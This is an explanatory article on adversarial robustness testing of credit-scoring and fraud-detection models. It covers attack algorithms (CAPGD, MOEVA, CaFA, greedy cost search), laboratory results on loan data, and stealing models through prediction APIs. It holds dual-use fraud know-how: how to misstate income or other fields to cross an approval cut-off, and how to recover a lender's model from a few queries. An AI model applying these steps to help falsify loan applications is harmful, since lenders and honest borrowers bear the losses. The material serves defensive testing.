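Early attacks on images limited the distance between the altered picture and the original so that the two would look alike. Kireev and colleagues point out that this makes little sense for a table. It isn't clear whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A fraudster has no reason to care whether a change is imperceptible, as long as it works and costs less than it brings in.

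Distance can also rank changes in the wrong order. Software often rescales numbers to run from 0 to 1 and gives each category its own column. Changing the loan purpose then moves one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a straight-line distance of about 1.41. Falsely raising income from the lowest figure in the data to the highest is a distance of 1. The change of loan purpose therefore counts as larger, even though it costs the applicant nothing and nobody checks the answer. Distance is also the same in both directions, although running up a card balance is much easier than paying one off.

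Kireev and colleagues instead put a dollar price on each change. For a data set of about 300,000 home-loan applicants, they assumed 10 cents to apply at a different hour, $10 for a new phone number, $100 to put a car temporarily in the applicant's name and $1,000 for a forged diploma. The price need not be proportional to the size of the change. To improve a credit score, an applicant can pay someone with excellent credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assumed that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 costs as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75.

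These prices are illustrative, and a lender should replace them with its own. Kireev and colleagues charged the attacker $1 for each extra dollar of income, which is far too much if the lender accepts the applicant's word, because lying is then free. The lender doesn't need exact prices, because a model that withstands an attacker whose costs are set too low also withstands one who has to pay more.

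The budget should depend on what the attacker stands to gain, since someone would spend more to obtain $15,000 than $1,000. In the same paper, the attacker goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by some desired profit, so the budget for each application is the gain minus that profit. For home loans, Kireev and colleagues set the gain equal to the full loan amount. This is realistic for a fraud ring that will never repay, but it overstates the incentive for a borrower who intends to repay.

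### Following the gradient with PGD and CAPGD

When the tester has full access to a neural network or a logistic regression like the one above, calculus can show which changes to try. The gradient lists how quickly the model's output changes as each input changes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a standard image attack that uses this list repeatedly. Its update rule is:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + *η* × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ)))

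*L* measures how far the model is from its original answer, ∇*L* is the gradient of *L*, and *η* is the step size. Each round moves every input slightly in the direction that helps the attacker. The projection *P* then brings the result back within the permitted distance of the original inputs.

PGD treats the inputs as unrelated. In the worked example, a step of one unit would raise income to $51,000 and cut the DTI to 29%, although debt payments of $15,000 are 29.4% of that income. The constrained version that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues introduced in 2021 therefore subtracts a penalty from *L* for each broken rule. If two quantities should be equal, the penalty is the difference between them. If one must not exceed another, the penalty is the excess. An application with an income of $60,000 and a DTI of 30% would have a penalty of 5, because the correct DTI is 25%.

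Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy improved on this with CAPGD, short for Constrained Adaptive PGD. With *L*′ standing for *L* minus the penalties, each round has two steps:

*z*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + *η* × ∇*L*′(*x*ₖ))

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *R*(*P*(*x*ₖ + 0.75 × (*z*ₖ₊₁ − *x*ₖ) + 0.25 × (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁)))

The first line computes a trial step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, so that the search keeps some momentum. *R* is the repair step, which recalculates every feature that a constraint defines in terms of other features. In the example, it would change the DTI from 29% to 29.4%.

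CAPGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased *L*′, or if the best result has stopped improving. It also runs from two starting points, the original application and a random one nearby, in case the first leads only to invalid applications. Because the repair comes after the projection, it can push an application back over the distance limit. A final check must therefore cover the constraints, the decision and the distance.

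When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair step, the attack became clearly weaker on the credit data but hardly changed on data about phishing addresses and hospital patients. The repair step is important for lenders because credit data contains many features that software calculates from other features.

### Why tree ensembles need a search

Many scoring models are ensembles of decision trees, and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that attacks work against these too. But gradients don't help with these attacks. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the DTI is above 28%. Lowering the DTI from 30% to 29% doesn't change any result, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. At 28% the score jumps, so the gradient doesn't exist there. An ensemble of hundreds of trees has more jumps, but its score is still flat between them.

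A tester who overlooks this may conclude that a model is robust when the attack was unsuited to it. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a tree ensemble that classifies network traffic. One attack, which estimates the gradient by making tiny changes and measuring their effect, changed none of the model's answers on 1,000 records, probably because those changes never reached a jump. Another attack, which draws on the distribution of the real data, changed 89.2% of the answers.

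MOEVA, the second attack from the 2021 paper by Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, is an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original application. In each generation it combines pairs of candidates, randomly alters some mutable features and scores the results on three quantities it tries to minimise: the probability of default, the distance from the original and the total penalty for broken constraints.

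Three candidates from the worked example show how the selection works. The distances measure income in thousands of dollars and DTI in percentage points.

| Candidate | Default probability | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income $60,000, DTI 30% | 0.426 | 10.0 | 5 |
| Income $60,000, DTI 25% | 0.366 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Income $56,000, DTI 26.8% | 0.396 | 6.8 | 0 |

The first candidate is worse than the third on every objective, so MOEVA would tend to discard it. It can keep the other two because one has a lower default probability and the other is closer to the true application. Keeping both gives the next generation a more varied set of candidates to build on than ranking by a single combined score would.

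The search is slow. In the 2024 tests, MOEVA ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, so it scored about 10,000 candidates for each application it attacked. It also needs the model's predicted probability, because an approval or decline alone gives it almost no information for improving the candidates. A lender can run the search on its own model overnight, but an outsider sending the same queries through a live scoring API would be easy to notice.

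The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines CAPGD and MOEVA. It runs CAPGD on every application, then runs MOEVA on those that CAPGD did not turn into valid approvals. On the Lending Club data, CAPGD took 1 to 5 seconds against each of five neural networks, MOEVA took 49 to 124 seconds and CAA took 10 to 83 seconds. CAPGD and MOEVA also each succeeded on some applications where the other failed. Only the MOEVA stage is useful against a tree ensemble.

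Kireev and colleagues offer another search that works on trees and uses dollar costs directly. It considers every permitted change to a single field and picks the one that moves the score furthest per dollar. It repeats this from the new application until the model approves or the budget runs out. The attacks found by this greedy search cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. The median attack cost no more than the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much as necessary. The experiments avoided features that depend on one another, so a lender using this search would have to recalculate the DTI and similar features after every change.

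### Learning the constraints from data

The constraints for CAPGD and MOEVA have to be written by hand, which takes time, and people forget rules that seem too obvious to write down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead mines denial constraints from the data. Each denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all be true of a pair of rows.

For loan data, one such rule would be that if one applicant has a higher income than another and debt payments that are no larger, the first applicant's DTI cannot be higher. Suppose the training data contains someone with debt payments of $16,000, an income of $55,000 and a DTI of 29.1%. An altered application with debt payments of $15,000, an income of $60,000 and a DTI of 30% then breaks the rule. The software can reject it without being given the formula for DTI.

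CaFA then attacks in three stages:

- A version of PGD adapted to tables scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole numbers and keeps exactly one category active.
- The software repeats the attack while freezing the least useful feature each time, to reduce the number of fields the attacker has to change.
- A logic solver adjusts as few of the remaining values as it can until the application satisfies the mined rules. The adjustment can undo the approval, so the tester has to score the result again.

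CaFA uses two measures of an attacker's effort. The first is the largest change to any numerical feature, as a share of that feature's range. Ben-Tov and colleagues capped this at one thirtieth. The second is the number of fields changed. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $200,000, an applicant could misstate income by about $6,700, which is enough for the applicant in the worked example. But a single outlier can make the cap too loose to be useful. The uncleaned Lending Club records include an income of $8.7 million, which would raise the limit to about $290,000.

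Mined rules are also imperfect. On data about a bank's marketing calls, the chosen set of 5,000 rules caught 75.1% of the rows that Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately broken, but also rejected 11.7% of genuine ones. A set of 3.5 million rules caught every broken row but rejected 85.6% of genuine ones. In a trial on 11 real phishing websites, adding the mined rules produced no more workable attacks than changing fewer features did. A lender that knows how its software calculates the DTI should write that rule by hand and use mining to look for others.

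| Method | What the tester needs | Tree ensembles | Treatment of constraints | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | Gradients | No | Penalty and repair | Distance |
| MOEVA | About 10,000 scores per application | Yes | Penalty as an objective | Distance |
| CAA | Gradients and scores | MOEVA stage only | Both of the above | Distance |
| CaFA | Gradients and sample data | No | Mined rules and a solver | Largest scaled change, number of fields |
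| Greedy search | Often thousands of scores | Yes | Tester lists the permitted changes | Dollars |

### Tests that need no attack code

A team can find many weaknesses with a spreadsheet and a test copy of the scoring system. The simplest method is a one-field sweep, like the income table in the worked example. The team takes several hundred declined applications close to the cut-off and raises one mutable feature in small steps. At each step it recalculates everything that depends on that feature and notes when the decision changes. It then does the same for every other mutable feature, including each possible loan purpose. Features that change many decisions within the lender's verification tolerance need attention first. A sweep will miss pairs of small lies that change the decision only when combined, so the team still needs the search algorithms.

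The same runs can also check whether the model is monotonic. A higher income should never raise the estimated risk if nothing else gets worse, and another missed payment should never lower it. Tree ensembles can break these rules where they have little training data, which gives some applicants a reason to understate their income. Passing the check doesn't make a model hard to fool. The model in the worked example is monotonic, but an 11% misstatement is still enough to fool it.

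Blank fields should be tested separately because software has to fill them with some value. Suppose the lender replaces a missing income with the average, $65,000. The applicant who earns $50,000 could then get approved by leaving the field blank, with a DTI of 23.1% and a default probability of 0.33. Automated tools can miss this. AURORA, a testing tool built by Silva and colleagues, treats a record as invalid if none of a category's columns is active, although they acknowledge that leaving out a feature can produce such a record.

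Extreme values test the code around the model. An income of zero makes the DTI impossible to calculate, and some systems might store the result as zero, the best possible ratio. The team should also try negative numbers, very large numbers and an income typed in cents. These tests have to go through the real form or API, because a value that would make the model give a wrong score is harmless if the form rejects it.

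The team should also send fields that contradict each other. It could use the partner API to submit the true income of $50,000, debt payments of $15,000 and a false DTI of 25%. If the server accepts the partner's ratio, the default probability falls to 0.39 and the loan is approved. The server should instead recalculate the DTI or reject the application.

Finally, the team can apply repeatedly as the same fictitious person, stating a different income each time. Even if the team learns only whether each application was approved, it can use each result to halve the range that contains the lowest approved income. If that income is between $50,000 and $100,000, seven applications will locate it to within $500. The team should record whether anything in the system compares each new application with the earlier ones, and at which attempt someone notices.

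### What to report

The main figure is the share of declined applications that the tester turned into valid approvals, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call the feasible success rate. If an attack on 1,000 declined applications produces 800 approvals, but 500 of those break a domain constraint, only 300 are valid and the rate is 30%. Some papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of altered applications that the model still classifies correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two figures add up to 100% only if the tester starts with cases that the model originally got right.

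Counting invalid applications can greatly change the result. In the network traffic test, an attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the model's answers, but it did so by putting values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only zero or one. After AURORA reduced the weight of unrealistic records, the figure was 0.12%. A version of the same attack that put only zeros and ones in those columns changed 42.9%. AURORA does not yet check relationships between features, so a lender would have to add its own test for the DTI.

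Reports should give the result of the strongest attack as well as the average, since an attacker can use whichever method works. AURORA gave the network traffic model a robustness score of 65 out of 100 when it averaged the attacks adapted to tables, and 13 when it counted only the most effective. With the unadapted image attacks, even the worst-case score was 73. Reports should also state how long the search ran. In the 2024 tests, one network for detecting hijacked computers had 94% accuracy after 100 generations of MOEVA and 0% after 1,000.

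The second measure is the median cost of a successful change, in dollars or as a percentage overstatement. The median is safer than the mean, which a few very expensive successes can distort. But because it covers only successes, it can mislead a team comparing two models. If a defence stops all the expensive attacks and none of the cheap ones, the median falls even though the model has improved. Reporting the success rate at several budgets, such as $0, $100 and $1,000, avoids this problem.

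Money lost at the cut-off is the third. Suppose the lender in the worked example lends $10,000, loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults and earns $4,000 if the borrower repays. With a default probability of *p*, its expected loss is:

loss = *p* × $6,000 − (1 − *p*) × $4,000

The expected loss is zero at the cut-off of 0.40. The calculation must use the probability from the truthful application, since the lie changes only the score. For the applicant at 0.45, the expected loss is $500. Using the probability from the altered application, 0.366, would make the same loan appear to earn about $340. An applicant whose true probability is 0.80 would cost the lender $4,000. Two models with the same success rate can therefore expose a lender to very different losses. The formula doesn't apply to fraud rings, which can cost the lender the full $10,000.

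The lender doesn't know which declined applicants would have defaulted, because it never lent to them. Researchers avoid this problem by using only loans that were made and treating the borrowers who defaulted as the "declined" cases. A lender testing real declines has to rely on its own model's estimates of default, which may be less accurate for people unlike its past borrowers. The total loss from the test is also an upper limit, because it assumes that every declined applicant finds and tells the most effective lie. To forecast its actual losses, the lender needs to know how many applicants lie and by how much, which it can estimate by verifying a random sample of stated incomes.

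## What laboratory tests on credit data have found

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems*, attacked a model that the bank BGL BNP Paribas was using in Luxembourg to decide whether customers could overdraw their accounts. They knew of no earlier research that had attacked a working system in finance.

The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 500 decision trees. It had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months and was right about 80% of the time on test data. Approvals took effect automatically, while an employee reviewed each refusal and could overrule it. The researchers treated 16 of the 46 features as mutable. They held fixed the features that the bank controls and those that summarise a customer's history.

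The researchers first tried three general-purpose attacks. One worked directly on the trees and changed 75% of the model's decisions. The other two worked on a neural network trained to imitate the forest, and changed 17% and 80%. But none of the altered requests satisfied the domain constraints, so the valid success rate was zero for all three. This is to be expected, because an attack that changes each column separately will almost always break a rule that requires an exact relationship between columns.

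Ghamizi and colleagues then built CoEvA2, an evolutionary search similar to MOEVA. It adds its objectives into one weighted score, with a weight of 1,000 for satisfying the constraints, 100 for obtaining a larger overdraft, 2 for changing the decision and 1 for staying close to the original request. The search requires the model's output probabilities and knowledge of its features, but not of its internal workings. In a test on 4,000 requests that the model correctly refused, it found valid altered versions that the model approved for 8.45%, or about 340.

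The paper also reports 13,000 valid examples, but each search keeps 40 candidates, so these are probably close variants of the same 340 or so requests. Running all 4,000 searches took about 24 days, and each search could score up to 400,000 candidates.

The researchers retrained the model on the examples that had fooled it, labelled with their correct outcomes. When they attacked the new model under similar conditions, the search failed. This is better evidence than replaying the old examples would have been, because a new search could have found new weaknesses. A different search might still succeed.

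### Stronger attacks on Lending Club loans

Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on Lending Club loans in 2024. They had full access to each network and attacked only the bad loans it had classified correctly. The gradient attack from 2021 changed none of the results. Under their newer attack, CAA, four of the five networks caught less than 8% of bad loans.

They then retrained the networks on examples made with PGD and ran CAA again. The table gives the percentage of bad loans that each network caught.

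| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, CAA | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN, and did little for VIME. It ruined STG, which had been the most robust network before retraining, and TabNet, which ended up approving every bad loan even when nobody attacked it. A lender therefore can't assume that a defence that worked on one network will work on another, even with the same loans.

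These percentages cover only bad loans, so they don't measure how often a network refuses good applicants. A network that refused every applicant would score 100% in all four columns. A lender would need to know how many good applicants the retrained TabTransformer refuses before relying on its 70.3%.

### Foundation models and their context

A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many artificial tables. A lender can use it without further training by supplying a set of past loans with their outcomes, called the context, together with each new application. Because setup is quick, such models are also convenient for attackers who want to practise on a stand-in for the model they are targeting.

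*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on Lending Club data with a context of up to 10,000 loans. Without an attack, both caught about 60% of bad loans. Under the CAA attack, TabPFNv2 caught 9.0% and TabICL 10.2%. Tree ensembles also caught fewer bad loans under attack, with XGBoost falling from 67.9% to 10.3% and a random forest from 64.6% to 27.5%.

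Those attackers could see everything, including the context. Djilani and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a stand-in model. TabPFNv2 caught 9.9% of bad loans when the applications were made to fool VIME, almost the same as under a direct attack, and 52.1% when they were made to fool STG. An attacker who can't see the target may therefore do very well or very badly, depending on the choice of stand-in.

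The attack's success also depended on the attacker's data. When the stand-in was another copy of TabPFNv2 with the same context as the target, the target caught 9.2% of bad loans. It caught 32.6% when the stand-in had 10,000 loans drawn from the same full training set, and 46.0% when the stand-in had only a tenth of the target's context. The last two figures varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that keeping the context secret gives some protection.

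The researchers' preferred defence alters the context and leaves the model unchanged. They split the context loans into five parts, attack one part while the other four serve as context, and return the altered loans to the context with their true outcomes. They repeat this for each part, over up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original loan so that the changes don't accumulate. The table compares this defence with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself.

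| Defence | Bad loans TabPFNv2 caught under CAA | Bad loans TabICL caught under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Fine-tuning on CAA examples | 12.0% | 20.4% |
| Context altered with CAPGD | 14.7% | 20.8% |
| Context altered with CAA | 41.2% | 39.6% |

The altered context had almost no effect on ordinary performance. TabPFNv2's ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one, fell from 0.712 to 0.710, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But most of the benefit depended on preparing the context with the same attack used in the test. Even the best result was well below the 63% to 70% that adversarially trained RLN and TabTransformer achieved. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 81.5% for a retrained STG on these loans, but its results section gives 13.4%.

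### The University of Twente benchmark

Niewzwaag and colleagues, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, asked whether training against one attack protects a model from others. They used the 396,030 Lending Club loans and six mutable features described earlier. They tested a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

They rescaled each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1, then applied four kinds of change:

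- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of 0.1 in the direction that makes default look less likely.
- PGD takes up to 40 steps of 0.01, within the same overall limit of 0.1.
- DeepFool has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that crosses the cut-off.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, without using the gradient.

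The first three attacks require full access to the model. FGSM and PGD produced identical results on the logistic regression, as expected, because the best direction for changing its inputs is always the same, so the next table leaves out PGD. "Defaults caught" is the share of bad loans that the model classified as defaults, and "good loans passed" is the share of repaid loans that it classified correctly.

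| Model | Test loans | ROC AUC | Defaults caught | Good loans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| | FGSM | 0.862 | 0.650 | 0.839 |
| | DeepFool | 0.870 | 0.562 | 0.839 |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.861 | 0.737 | 0.806 |
| Neural network | Unaltered | 0.901 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| | FGSM | 0.873 | 0.698 | 0.825 |
| | DeepFool | 0.878 | 0.751 | 0.825 |
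| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.855 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Transformer | Unaltered | 0.905 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| | FGSM | 0.868 | 0.656 | 0.840 |
| | DeepFool | 0.856 | 0.505 | 0.840 |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.864 | 0.739 | 0.808 |

ROC AUC understates the damage to a lender with a fixed cut-off. Of the about 12,300 defaults in each test set, FGSM got roughly 1,300 additional ones approved and DeepFool about 2,400, even though DeepFool hurt the logistic regression's ROC AUC less. DeepFool moves each loan only just past the cut-off, which changes the decision but barely changes the ranking.

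The DeepFool results for the two neural models are less certain because the paper's appendix gives a second set of averages that differs from the table. The share of defaults caught is 0.644 for the neural network and 0.602 for the transformer in the appendix, compared with 0.751 and 0.505 in the table. The logistic regression's figure is nearly the same in both.

Restricting the attacker to six features made the attacks much weaker. In a preliminary test without that restriction, steps of the same size reduced ROC AUC to 0.78 with FGSM and 0.74 with PGD. A step of 0.1 can still be a large misstatement. If the highest income left in the data were $250,000, the step would be about $25,000.

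### What adversarial training did and did not transfer

For adversarial training, Niewzwaag and colleagues mixed 80% unaltered loans with 20% altered ones. They trained separate models on each kind of change, plus one on a mixture. These are the ROC AUC scores for two of the three model families.

| Model | Training | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
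| | FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| | FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM did not protect against salt-and-pepper noise. Both models did slightly worse on the noise than after ordinary training, and the neural network fell from 0.855 to 0.852. Training on the noise did not help against FGSM either, except for a gain of 0.002 in the logistic regression. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that a lender that tests only the attack it trained against will overestimate its protection, and they recommend mixed training when the attacker's method is unknown.

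But salt-and-pepper noise is a poor imitation of a dishonest applicant. It can lower a stated income as easily as raise it, and it made the ordinary models predict more defaults overall. The weak transfer shows that gradient training doesn't protect a model against crude corruption, but not how such a model would handle a plausible lie from someone who doesn't know the gradient.

The paper also reports that adversarial training did little harm to the neural models' performance on unaltered loans and sometimes improved it. After FGSM training, the transformer's accuracy rose from 0.824 to 0.846, but the share of defaults it caught fell from 0.759 to 0.684. Accuracy improved because most loans are good and the retrained model approved more of them. A lender could move the cut-off to catch more defaults, but would lose some of the gain in accuracy.

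### Why the retrained models did better under attack

The strangest scores in the table are those above 0.94. After FGSM training, the logistic regression scored 0.947 on altered loans but only 0.898 on unaltered ones. It caught 86.8% of defaults when the borrower's data had been falsified and 71.0% when it hadn't. Taken literally, this means that falsifying their data would have made dishonest borrowers more likely to be flagged as likely to default.

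Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift features by a fixed amount, which the retrained model learns to recognise. A further possible reason, inferred here from their tables and not reported in the paper, is that they appear to have altered only the loans that went bad. The share of good loans passed is the same to three decimal places before and after every gradient attack. In the ordinary logistic regression, FGSM reduced predicted defaults from 17,453 to 16,118, and the drop in defaults caught accounts for practically all of that fall of 1,335. Altering only bad loans would also fit the researchers' description of attacks that push defaults towards the "paid" class.

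If so, every training loan with an artificially raised income and lowered debt ratio had ended in default, and the model could learn that combination as a sign of default. In reality, some people who overstate their income repay the loan. A model trained this way might refuse them, along with honest applicants whose finances happen to look similar.

The retrained logistic regression's ROC AUC rose under the test attack, which implies that the researchers aimed the attack at a different model, presumably the ordinary one. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a gradient attack on it can only make a defaulter look safer or leave the score unchanged. With the good loans unaltered, such an attack could not have raised ROC AUC. An attacker who probed the retrained model would look for changes that work on that model. These might include understating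 income, if the model had learned to treat a high income as a sign of risk.

DeepFool training gives more believable results, because the size of the change differs from loan to loan, leaving less of a pattern to recognise. After this training, the logistic regression caught a 0.768 share of DeepFool-altered defaults, up from 0.562 and close to its 0.765 on unaltered loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe this as genuine hardening, but the same caution applies because the good loans again appear to be unaltered.

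A better test would alter good and bad loans at the same rate and repeat the attack after each round of training. It would also keep the truthful application whenever falsifying it didn't help.

The researchers repeated the benchmark on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another American peer-to-peer lender. Without an attack, the models' ROC AUC was only about 0.70. FGSM reduced the neural network's score from 0.698 to 0.588, and DeepFool reduced it to 0.545, not far above chance. Oddly, after FGSM training the neural network again scored higher on altered loans (0.811) than on unaltered ones (0.705).

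The Prosper scores are a reason to question the main data set. Djilani and colleagues obtained about 0.71 on Lending Club loans, while the Twente models scored 0.90 on loans from the same lender. Differences in how the two teams prepared the data may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a feature in the Twente data reveals the outcome. Until someone checks this, the comparisons between attacks are more useful than the scores.

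### Feedzai's attack propagation

All the tests so far start from a finished row of features, but a fraudster can change only the raw data. The company's software calculates many of the features from that data and other people's records. If an applicant uses a new phone, for instance, the lender's count of recent applications from the applicant's device drops to one. If a broker inflates one client's income, the average income of all that broker's clients rises slightly.

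Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, built a training method that tracks such effects. They worked with the fraud-detection company Feedzai and used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. These are not loan applications, but the difficulty is the same. The company's model had about 250 calculated features, including totals and counts over time periods.

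Each round of the method has four steps:

1. The software selects some of the fraudulent payments and searches for changes to their raw data, such as the amount, time, location or card.
2. It updates the calculated features. If a card's total for the past hour is $1,200 and the fraudster cuts a $100 payment to $50, the new total is $1,150.
3. It retrains the model, a tree ensemble, on data that include the altered payments.
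4. It attacks the new model afresh and stops when performance no longer improves.

Changing the time of a payment is harder to handle, because the totals for the past hour may then include different payments. Recalculating every total exactly would take too long, so Melo and colleagues used estimates. For busy merchants, they looked up the average value at the new time. For individual cards, they trained separate models to estimate the change and dropped the features that these models estimated badly.

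They also gave each change a cost from 0 to 100, based on interviews with fraud experts. Hiding one's location was rated 4, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49. The attacker could combine changes as long as their total cost stayed within a set limit.

The search accepts a change only if it lowers the fraud score, which rules out the strange result in the Twente benchmark, where attacks made fraud easier to detect. Moderate attacks reduced the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, measured with alerts on no more than 1% of legitimate payments. Under the most aggressive attacks, the model did no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of these losses but reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

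Training on larger attacks did not always produce a better model. The model trained without any card changes performed best against small attacks. A lender that mainly faces applicants who exaggerate their income might therefore do worse if it trains its model on attacks by a fraud ring with hundreds of stolen identities.

### Attackers' knowledge, costs and numbers

In most of these experiments, the attacker knew more than an outsider would. Djilani and colleagues describe full access to the model and its context as the worst case for the defender, and their transfer tests show how much the results change without that access. Even CoEvA2, which does not use the model's internals, could use 400,000 scores to alter one overdraft request, more than any customer could obtain. If the attack was strong, a low success rate is therefore better evidence that a model is safe in practice than a high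 rate is that it is vulnerable.

The tests mostly leave out what it costs to falsify an application. Simonetto and colleagues limited the distance between the false application and the true one to 0.5, which could rule out a free lie about the loan's purpose while allowing an expensive lie. Experts supplied the Feedzai costs, but Melo and colleagues call them illustrative. Kireev and colleagues took some of their costs from darknet markets, where a different type of payment card cost about $20. These prices leave out the risk of getting caught, which may matter more than the price to a broker who could lose a contract.

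The experiments also don't measure how often attacks happen. Niewzwaag and colleagues measured what happens when every defaulter submits altered data. If only 5% of defaulters did so, FGSM would reduce the share of all defaults that the logistic regression catches from 75.8% to about 75.3%, and DeepFool would reduce it to about 74.8%. The Lending Club data list a verification status for each loan, which suggests that the lender did not check every income, so some of the "unaltered" applications may already contain lies.

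## Copying a scoring model through its API, and what rate limits change

An attacker who has a copy of a lender's model can test as many applications on it as they like. The attack on the Luxembourg overdraft model could use 400,000 scores for one request, and a copy on a laptop would supply them all without the bank seeing anything. The attacker then submits only the application that the copy has approved. A limit on applications can therefore help only earlier, while the attacker is still collecting the answers needed to build the copy.

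Researchers grade a copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes related work on neural networks in which a copy with only about 80% fidelity was enough to prepare altered inputs that usually fooled the original too. A fraud ring would still prefer an exact copy, because each refused application may waste a stolen identity.

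### Solving a logistic regression

A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, a weight for each input and a constant. If the API returns a probability, the attacker can convert it to log-odds, which equal the weighted sum of the inputs plus the constant. Each answer gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all the weights and the constant.

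Copying the two-input model used earlier to illustrate input tests takes three queries. Suppose an attacker with $15,000 a year in debt payments requests quotes with three different incomes to find *a*, *b* and *c* in log-odds = *a* + *b* × DTI + *c* × income, with income in thousands of dollars.

| Stated income | DTI | Probability returned | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 30% | 0.450 | *a* + 30*b* + 50*c* = −0.20 |
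| $60,000 | 25% | 0.366 | *a* + 25*b* + 60*c* = −0.55 |
| $100,000 | 15% | 0.190 | *a* + 15*b* + 100*c* = −1.45 |

The solution is *a* = −1.2, *b* = 0.05 and *c* = −0.01, which is the whole model. If the attacker also knows the cut-off of 0.40, they can work out without another query that an income of about $55,600 would get approval.

A real model also has inputs that the applicant can't set, such as missed payments. These stay the same in every query about one person, so their effect becomes part of the constant term. An attacker who controls six numerical inputs therefore needs seven answers, however many columns come from the credit bureau. Those seven answers are all the attacker needs to falsify that person's application, though they aren't enough to reproduce the full model.

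Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on logistic regressions built from public data. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. The number of queries didn't depend on how much data the original model was trained on.

They then attacked a logistic regression that predicted income from census records and ran on Amazon's machine learning service. This took 1,485 queries, because Amazon's software sorted each number into bins before applying the weights and the attackers had to find the edges of the bins. The attack took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents.

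### Mapping a decision tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree has no weights to solve for. Its tests lead each application to an end point, called a leaf, and all applications in the same leaf get the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues used the answer to recognise the leaf. If two applications both come back as "decline, 71.3%", they have probably reached the same one. The attack has four steps:

1. Send an application and record the answer.
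2. Change one number, such as income, to its lowest and highest permitted values. If the answer changes, keep halving the interval until the threshold is clear. On a scale from 0 to 100, finding a threshold to the nearest 0.1 takes about ten queries.
3. Try each possible category for fields such as loan purpose.
4. Treat every new answer as an unexplored leaf, and repeat from there until none are left.

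One test copied a decision tree hosted on BigML, a service for building and sharing models. The tree had 26 leaves and was trained on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records. The basic attack produced an exact copy in 1,722 queries. A faster version took 1,150, or about 44 per leaf, but it works only if the API accepts incomplete applications, because it starts with a blank application and fills in one field at a time.

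Tramèr and colleagues trained the BigML and Amazon models in their own accounts. The attacks prove that the two services returned enough information to copy a model, but nobody was defending these models. The number of queries needed also varies widely between trees. A 318-leaf tree built from tax records took 29,609 queries with incomplete inputs and 101,057 with only complete inputs. When *TrEEStealer* (2026) repeated the 2016 attack on other trees trained with BigML, the attack copied one perfectly but ran out of time on another because it needed too many queries.

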